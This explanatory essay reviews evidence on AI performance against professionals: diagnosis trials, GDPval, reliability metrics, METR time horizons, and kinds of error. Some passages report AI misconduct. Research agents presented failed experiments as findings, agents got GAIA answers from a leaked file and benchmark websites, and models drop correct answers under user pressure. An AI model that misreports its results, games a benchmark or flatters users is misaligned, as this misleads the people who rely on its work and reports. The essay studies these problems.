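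*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on the method. The researchers chose patients at random from two weeks of emergency-room visits that ended in admission to a general ward or intensive care. The models and two experienced doctors received the same text from each patient's record at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission. Each time, they listed up to five possible diagnoses. Software put all the lists into the same format, and two other doctors scored them without knowing the source. The blinding worked, since one scorer chose "can't tell" when judging the source of 84% of the lists and the other did so for 94%.

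This table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it, for the 76 patients in the *Science* paper:

| | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At the first assessment, o1 was right for 51 patients, while the two doctors were right for 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the better doctor was only two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two assessments.

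The experiment meets most of the conditions for a fair test, and it used untidy hospital notes instead of cases polished for teaching. Its main weakness is that it included only two doctors, too few to represent the profession, and the gap between them at admission was larger than the gap between the better one and o1. Both were specialists in internal medicine, so KIOS's headline, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*, overstates the comparison. o1 was never compared with the emergency doctors who treated these patients, and it depended on their work, because the notes it read at the second and third points included their own account of what they thought was wrong.

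The reference standard was also partly a matter of judgement. The two doctors who scored the lists had earlier settled on each patient's final diagnosis after reading the full record, including follow-up visits. They scored the lists separately and gave the same score only 54% of the time. Since they didn't know who had written which list, their disagreement adds noise without obviously favouring o1.

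The task was narrower than the work of an emergency doctor. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, outside researcher Gustavo Carneiro pointed out that o1 gave second opinions and made no decisions about real patients. Wei Xing, also an outside researcher, noted that nobody had examined which patients o1 got wrong. Its mistakes might be concentrated among old people or those who speak little English, which an average would not show.

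The earlier version of the paper claimed "superhuman" ability in every experiment. The journal version dropped the word, which seems right. On six written cases that researchers have never released to the public, o1-preview's median score was 97%, against 74% for doctors with their usual reference tools, but the difference was not statistically significant because there were so few cases. o1-preview also did not list significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss than doctors did.

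### Diagnosis with a simulated patient

The Harvard tests gave o1 whatever the hospital staff had already written down. A doctor also has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a program built to do this too, by having a language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

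Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built a test of diagnosis from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions or orders tests. One language model has the case file and reveals findings only when asked, and another grades the final diagnosis. The diagnostic program MAI-DxO, using OpenAI's o3 model, got about 80% right, or 85.5% in its most accurate setting. Experienced British and American general doctors averaged 20%.

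According to Medical Economics (2025), those doctors could not use textbooks, colleagues or AI tools. In normal practice, a general doctor would look things up and then, very probably, refer such a patient to a specialist. The comparison therefore showed that MAI-DxO was better at diagnosing rare diseases than a generalist working from memory.

Microsoft published a revised study in *Science* in October 2026, in which doctors could consult reference materials. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO scored 83.2% on the complex cases and the doctors scored 36.1%. The doctors' score was 16 points higher than in the first study. Reference materials may not explain the whole increase, since other details could have changed too, but it suggests how much the rules affected the first result. The revised study still didn't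 include specialists or medical teams, as UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes, although they usually handle such patients.

It is also unclear whether the two scores come from the same cases. IBTimes UK reports 304 cases for both the system and the doctors, while Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* reports that the comparison with doctors used the 56 cases that Microsoft had kept out of the system's development. A difference in cases could change the size of the 47-point gap, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

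In the simulation, the gatekeeper answers every clear question in tidy clinical language, whereas real patients forget things or leave them out. Doctors also can't learn anything by looking at the patient. When someone orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, and it has access to the final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues had doctors check 508 of its replies for hints. The doctors flagged eight as possible problems but found none that gave the diagnosis away. Doctors also checked the automatic marker, and in four of the five cases where they disagreed with it, it had been too strict. The simulation thus seems to have worked as designed, but every patient in it has a disease that journal editors considered worth publishing. A program that diagnoses rare diseases too readily would do well here, but in an ordinary doctor's surgery it would send healthy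 people for needless tests.

The revised study added 325 cases that were more ordinary, taken from the records of patients admitted through an American hospital's emergency department. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases and the doctors scored 46.8%. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed the recorded diagnoses in 71 cases from the wider collection and corrected 13 (18%). If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, both scores are off by an unknown amount.

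Much of the success comes from the underlying model rather than MAI-DxO's panel of simulated doctors. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, with only a short prompt, got 78.9% of the complex cases right. MAI-DxO added about four percentage points and cut the estimated cost of tests, $8,400 per case, by around $3,000. On the emergency cases, it made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. The panel helped the newer GPT-5.5 more on the complex cases, raising its score from 72% to almost 87% according to Inc. Russia, but the model scored about 85% on the emergency cases with or without it.

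### Professional work and research

Most professional work can't be marked right or wrong the way a diagnosis can. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, covers tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or planning a patient's care. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and said which they preferred. In October 2025, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

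OpenAI reported much higher scores for later models, with 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These are OpenAI's own figures on its own test, and they count ties as successes. They measure which of two products an expert preferred, which is weaker evidence than a check of whether the product was correct. The tasks also come with clear instructions and all the necessary files, whereas at work, finding out what the client wants can be the harder part of the job.

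AI research is a test of what happens without such instructions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the main questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and web access to produce a paper worthy of a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed its work as they would any submission.

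Human reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the programming without help and had proposed ideas close to the researchers' own, but they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They left more than half of the money unspent, even though automated reviewers repeatedly judged the papers inadequate. Those reviewers identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way.

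This study is weak as a fair comparison. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the same question in their own way. They had spent months on it, while the agents had six days, and no human researcher was tested with the same time and budget. Two papers are also a small sample. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the problem of bias but argue that the papers were plainly poor. The unspent budgets and ignored instructions support their argument, since those facts don't depend on a reviewer's taste.

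The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to reviewers who don't know an AI wrote them, but reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. One of three papers by an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, which shows that the system can produce an acceptable paper but is little evidence of how reliably it does so.

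### Where parity is shown

The evidence that AI systems decide as well as people is strongest for repeated predictions from recorded facts. Simple formulas predict about as well as experts or better when past cases with known outcomes are available and the future resembles the past, a finding supported by 136 comparisons. In breast screening, the Swedish MASAI trial shows that radiologists supported by the AI system Transpara miss about as few cancers as pairs of radiologists do, but it doesn't show parity for other arrangements, and the result may not hold outside Sweden.

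In the bail study, the Harvard experiment and the MAI-DxO evaluation, the program did clearly better than people at a task that researchers had isolated from a larger job. These results only suggest that programs would match or beat people at the decisions people actually make. People might do better at the rest of the job because they can examine a patient or notice that a story doesn't make sense, but the program might equally do better because it doesn't get tired. GDPval suggests that models can match professionals on well-specified tasks, and the two research papers suggest that this does not extend to projects in which the agent must judge whether its own work is any good.

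Researchers have begun running better tests, with real patients. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel tested another diagnostic system, AMIE, during urgent-care visits while doctors watched. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO on real patients instead of simulated ones. Consenting patients at the same Boston hospital would use it alongside their normal care, and Microsoft would compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. To learn whether such systems leave patients better off, researchers would still have to randomly assign patients to care with or without them, as in the MASAI trial, and track their health over time.

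## What does a single accuracy figure leave out?

An accuracy figure is an average over cases, so it doesn't show how a system's failures are spread among them. For example, two agents can both be 80% accurate on ten tasks if agent A always solves the same eight and never the other two, while agent B solves each task 80% of the time.

The two agents differ in consistency, which means getting the same result when an agent repeats a task. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, note the share of attempts that succeed (*p*), and average one quantity over all the tasks:

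outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

A task that an agent always solves or always fails contributes 1, and a task it solves half the time contributes 0. Agent A therefore scores 1, and agent B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. This is the lowest possible score for an agent with 80% accuracy, because an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average.

Consistency is only useful alongside accuracy, because a model that fails steadily can also score high on consistency. On Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page, the model succeeds in only 20.5% of its attempts at customer-service tasks but has an outcome consistency of 0.76, because it fails mostly the same tasks each time.

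### One success or success every time

Testers also use two measures of repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ  and  pass^k = *p*ᵏ

A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks. With five attempts, the two agents get these results:

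| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 80% | 99.97% |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 80% | 33% |

Agent B is the better choice when someone can easily pick out the successes. A mathematician with proof-checking software can let it try five times and keep whichever proof passes, whereas agent A will fail on the same two theorems every time. Pass@k is the right measure for this kind of work if the check is dependable. If the check sometimes accepts wrong answers, every extra attempt is another chance for it to accept one.

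Pass^k suits work in which every answer takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request three times out of five. The agent decides each customer's request only once, so two people with identical claims can get opposite answers, and the airline may have to defend the difference in court.

A tester can't calculate pass^k from accuracy alone, since the two agents have the same accuracy but very different chances of five successes. The tester has to run the same tasks repeatedly to find out which kind of agent they have.

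### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). They presented the final version of their study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested the agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. From τ-bench, they used only the 26 sound airline tasks.

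Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then tested robustness, which means keeping performance when wording, tools or surroundings change slightly. They had GPT-4o reword each instruction in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and half-finished sentences of real users. They also made tools time out, return errors or send incomplete data, and they renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record of the attempt for broken rules.

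The study's twelve metrics fall into four groups:

| Group | What the metrics record |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data formats change, and when users reword the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
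| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious its violations are |

Each robustness score is the accuracy under the changed conditions divided by the normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when users reword their requests scores 0.75. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Safety stays separate, because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a disaster the hundredth time would still have an excellent average.

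The conference version corrects an earlier draft, whose figures still circulate. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' own results page, the draft's formula for outcome consistency gave 0 to every task that an agent sometimes solved and sometimes failed. A task solved four times in five should have scored 0.36. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file the test software had left accessible or from websites that host the benchmark, and they blocked access to both. The draft put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, and the corrected range is 55% to 87%.

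Even the corrected scores are slightly too high for an inconsistent agent. Agent B will sometimes solve a task five times out of five by luck, and its measured score after five runs would average about 0.49, although its true score is 0.36.

### What improved and what did not

Averaged over the two benchmarks, the agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while their overall reliability only ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated and break fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers suggest that agents have fewer ways to go wrong with τ-bench's fixed set of tools than on the open web.

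Outcome consistency improved little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The computing power they used for the same task also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

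Agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats, but some did much worse when the same request was reworded. The result for failing tools is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the paper's pseudocode, the test software triggers a fault in 20% of calls, then retries those calls up to three times with a rising chance of success. All three retries fail about 10% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls end in a lasting fault.

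The overall score also combines measures that differ in how much they vary between agents. Between the least reliable agent in the tracker and the most reliable, consistency rises from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94, while predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84. Robustness had little room to improve, which partly explains why the average moved so slowly. Predictability is not fully independent of accuracy, although the researchers intended their metrics to be. An agent that always claimed to be certain would have a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, so its predictability score would rise as it got more answers right, even if it never learned to recognise a mistake. The improvement that is independent of accuracy may therefore be even smaller than the overall score suggests.

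Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they tested each with a single set of supporting software. Their safety scores depend on a language model's judgement, and other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. Where they could, they set the models to vary their output as little as possible, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than those in the study. The study doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

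### Would enough capability make reliability redundant?

One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent needs no separate reliability test. An agent that is always right is perfectly consistent, and one that is right 99% of the time has an outcome consistency of at least 0.96. If accuracy keeps rising, the difference between agents A and B will shrink until it hardly matters.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. At any lower level, two equally accurate agents can fail in different ways, and an agent that does well on a benchmark may still do badly when users phrase requests differently. They also expect harder benchmarks to keep appearing as agents improve. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think agents that act alone when the stakes are high must reach 99.9% to 99.999%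 accuracy before the pattern of failures stops mattering, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to get there.

The reply is convincing for the agents tested, the best of which were right about 80% of the time. The threshold is a judgement that depends on the number of decisions and how much harm an error would do. An agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day with 99.9% accuracy still makes ten mistakes a day. If nobody can predict which ten decisions will be wrong, the organisation has to check every decision or accept the mistakes. Accepting them might be fine for sorting holiday photos but not for prescribing drugs.

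The blog post also acknowledges that progress in reliability, though slower than progress in accuracy, may not be slow in absolute terms. Extending the draft's trend in a straight line would put agents at full reliability in three years. The researchers doubt that the trend will stay linear, because they expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%.

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well on consistency but be of little use. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest choosing metrics that suit the job.

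### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

Accuracy also depends on which tasks are in the test, and an average over short and long tasks hides how quickly performance falls as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with time horizons, using the method described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled professionals take to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes those success rates.

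A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take human professionals two hours, not to how long an agent works alone. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The professionals come to each task without knowing the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or freelancer could do in that time.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to METR's report on the model, quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Someone who wants the agent to succeed four times in five must give it tasks less than a fifth as long. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Extending the same kind of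 curve through GPT-5's two values gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. That is a guess well beyond the data, but it shows that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to which tasks the model can do dependably.

An agent like A and an agent like B could both have a 50% success rate. METR tested GPT-5 six times on each of a set of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It solved about a third of them every time, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would have solved only about one in 64 of the tasks all six times. A user could therefore learn to anticipate many of its failures.

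*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced time horizons, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR says the 80% horizon follows a very similar trend. These results and the Princeton finding that reliability has hardly improved can both hold, because the two groups measure different things. METR's figures show that agents now complete tasks of a given length far more often, which makes them more dependable in the everyday sense. The Princeton metrics exclude that gain as far as possible and measure patterns in the remaining failures.

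In May 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR published its next large update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

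The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact values. In a pseudonymous reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems. Lengthening a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in the estimated success rate can change the horizon a lot.

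Agents' horizons may also be longer on benchmark tasks than in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon at 80% success on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Such data are hard to compare over time, because staff may give better agents harder work. But METR's own research also suggests a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work, since agents did worse on messier tasks and when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

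### How errors compound over many steps

Long tasks are difficult partly because they offer more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single error ruins the task, it will complete a 70-step task with probability

0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49

An agent with a 1% error rate per step fails about half the time on a 70-step task. Reducing the error rate to 0.1% raises its chance of completing the task to 93%. It also extends the agent's 50% horizon, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing, from about 70 to almost 700. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step thus makes the horizon ten times longer, which helps explain how horizons can grow so fast.

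In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this kind for METR's results. In his constant-hazard model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with a fixed half-life:

chance of success = 0.5 to the power (task length ÷ 50% horizon)

Under the model, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always about 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1.5% of it.

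The constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25. For the older o3, which has a 50% horizon of 92 minutes, the model predicts 30 minutes, and METR measured 20. Both agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard implies, and METR's fitted curves also give them more successes on very long ones. This is probably partly because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. GPT-5 always solved a third of the two-hour tasks and never solved another third, which is far from what we would expect if every task had the same failure rate.

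Agents that correct their own mistakes also depart from the model, because they need a correct result at the end rather than an unbroken series of correct steps. If an agent notices and repairs nine in ten of its errors, an error rate of 1% per step has the effect of a 0.1% rate. Repair can also change the shape of the curve, since a longer task brings more errors but also more opportunities to find them. For example, a programming agent that runs its code at step 60 may discover a mistake it made at step 10. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

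One error can also make later errors more likely, for example when an agent treats its own wrong conclusion as fact. Rabanser and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing Chat, which in early 2023 became argumentative and held on to false claims during long conversations. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

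## In what ways do AI answers go wrong?

Pan and colleagues sort AI failures by where they arise, from a single faulty component to a whole network of agents. This helps engineers repair the system, but knowing the causes of errors is more useful for judging an answer, because different causes leave different signs.

### Invented facts

A language model can produce false statements in fluent, confident prose, such as the details of a court case that never took place. Researchers call these hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

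Their explanation starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to produce text that resembles its examples. Spelling follows patterns, so a model with enough examples gets it right. Birthdays follow none. If the training data don't settle someone's birthday, a sentence with the wrong date looks just as plausible as one with the right date, and there are 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues connect this to a simpler task, in which the model has to sort a mixture of statements, half of them true and half false. Where wrong answers far outnumber right ones, and leaving out small corrections,

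share of false statements the model produces ≥ 2 × share of statements it would sort wrongly

If a model would misjudge whether a statement is true 10% of the time, at least about 20% of the statements it generates will be false. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate can be estimated from the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A naturalist reasons the same way when she catches many species only once and concludes that there are many others she hasn't caught.

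This happens even if every sentence in the training data is true. Invention isn't inevitable, though, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never invent anything. Later training could teach a model to give that answer when it should, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". Scoring rules that reward abstaining would change the incentive.

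The claim about pre-training rests on a proof. The claim about scoring is a plausible explanation without an experiment behind it, because Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. But models clearly differ in how readily they guess, and accuracy scores hide the difference. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law and health, publishes a net score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. If the net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, as its description implies, the results from the start of November 2026 work out roughly as follows:

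| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the benchmark but gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon.

There is no single current hallucination rate, because each test uses a different denominator. Artificial Analysis counts wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not answer correctly. The lowest rate was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon. A model can also get a low rate by declining to answer almost every question, which is probably how the tiny MiniCPM5-1B reached 1% on the previous version of the test, *AA-Omniscience*.

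In September 2026, OpenAI's internal test put the rate at 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI changed these figures to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of test questions, so outsiders can't tell what the figures mean. In *HalluScore* (2026), a test of Arabic questions chosen because they tend to cause errors, GPT-5 did best but made factual errors in 25% of its answers, compared with 33% for a Claude Opus model.

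The best-documented of these measurements is of how often models name software packages that do not exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download by name from public registries. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each in April 2026 and later checked the packages they named against the registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. An attacker can register an invented name and publish malicious code under it, which a programmer who trusts the model will then install. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malicious code.

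New models invent academic references much less often than older ones. In 2023, 55% of the references that ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for *The shelf life of LLM findings*, the models rarely invented any. Yet fake references in published papers have increased. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mehr Fake-Quellen in Fachartikeln* describes a study of half a million papers from January 2023 to March 2026, which found more than 1,100 suspected fakes and a rising rate. A medical AI researcher quoted in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* thinks this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

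An obscure subject and a false premise in the question are both warning signs. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that many studies have found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to make up facts about it. False premises caused errors in every model that *HalluScore* tested. Asking again can expose an invented answer, since a made-up birthday, for example, tends to change from one attempt to the next. But getting the same answer twice proves little, because all five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names. It is safer to look up the package, case or reference in an independent source.

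### Changed conditions

A program that learns from past cases picks up whatever cues went with the right answer in those cases. Some of these cues hold only in one hospital or for a few years, and the program keeps using them when they no longer work.

A well-known example is a model made by Epic, a supplier of hospital record systems, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had already adopted it when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. When a randomly chosen patient with sepsis was compared with a randomly chosen patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63% of the time. Guessing would achieve 50%, and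 Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

Part of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis, but a later study at the same hospital suggests that the model also relied on a misleading cue. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time based on scores from the whole stay, but only 53% of the time based on scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. A record of tests and treatment is a good sign of sepsis because doctors order them when they suspect it, so it can't help warn a doctor who suspects nothing. The hospital had already switched the alerts off in April 2020, when covid-19 patients set off many false ones.

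For a language model, the most common change is that facts become outdated after its training data end. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026 and published the results as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-known false claims. But on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment for asylum seekers, a rate the government had replaced in June 2025. Several chatbots correctly dated England's last major football trophy to 2025 on some days but gave 2022 on others.

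Full Fact's head pointed out that the chatbots sound equally confident whether or not their information is current, so users have to judge the risk of error from the question. If the answer could have changed recently, or depends on where the user lives, it needs a dated source. An organisation that runs a scoring program can watch for a sudden change in how many cases it flags, and can test the program on the organisation's own recent cases before using it. The Michigan study did this kind of test, but only after the model was already in use.

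### Agreement with the user

A language model may give a correct answer and then drop it because the user objects. This is an example of what researchers call sycophancy, a general tendency to side with the user. Training on human preferences is probably part of the cause, since people often prefer to hear that they are right. Earlier research summarised in *Not One Belief* (2026) found that sycophancy increased with such training and with model size.

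*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested how one small model from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family responded when a user challenged their answers. The Qwen model replaced 41.8% of its right answers with wrong ones and corrected only 12.5% of its wrong answers. For the Llama model, the figures were 43.1% and 14.0%. At these rates, if the Qwen model got 80 of 100 questions right and a user challenged every answer, it would lose about 33 right answers, gain two or three, and end with about 49.

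These rates are probably too high for the best current models. Queen and Zou retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The average tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had shrunk to a fifth of its original size or less, though individual models may still do it. The tendency to tailor praise to the user's preferences had become stronger.

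A single rate also hides important differences. For *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven leading models, each with and without the user's objection, to separate the objection's effect from ordinary variation between runs. The models that gave way most when the user asserted the opposite answer were mostly different from those that gave way most when the user only expressed doubt. Some changed answers were improvements. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

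*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations and found that they were often sycophantic. Instructing the models to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but it also made seven of them significantly colder towards users.

When a user objects and the model changes its answer, she can check any specific mistake it points to. If it only apologises and agrees, without giving a new reason, she has learned nothing about which answer is right. She can then ask again in a new conversation, without saying which answer she expects.

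### A stand-in for the real aim

A program can also do exactly what its designers specified and still give the wrong answer, because they specified a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people care about.

American hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who need extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. The program predicted the cost of each patient's care in the following year, which its designers treated as a measure of need. But American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same help. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the extra-care scheme, they had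 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The program did not use race as an input. It predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so a test of those predictions would have found nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the error by taking patients with the same score and comparing how many illnesses they had, which is a different measure of need.

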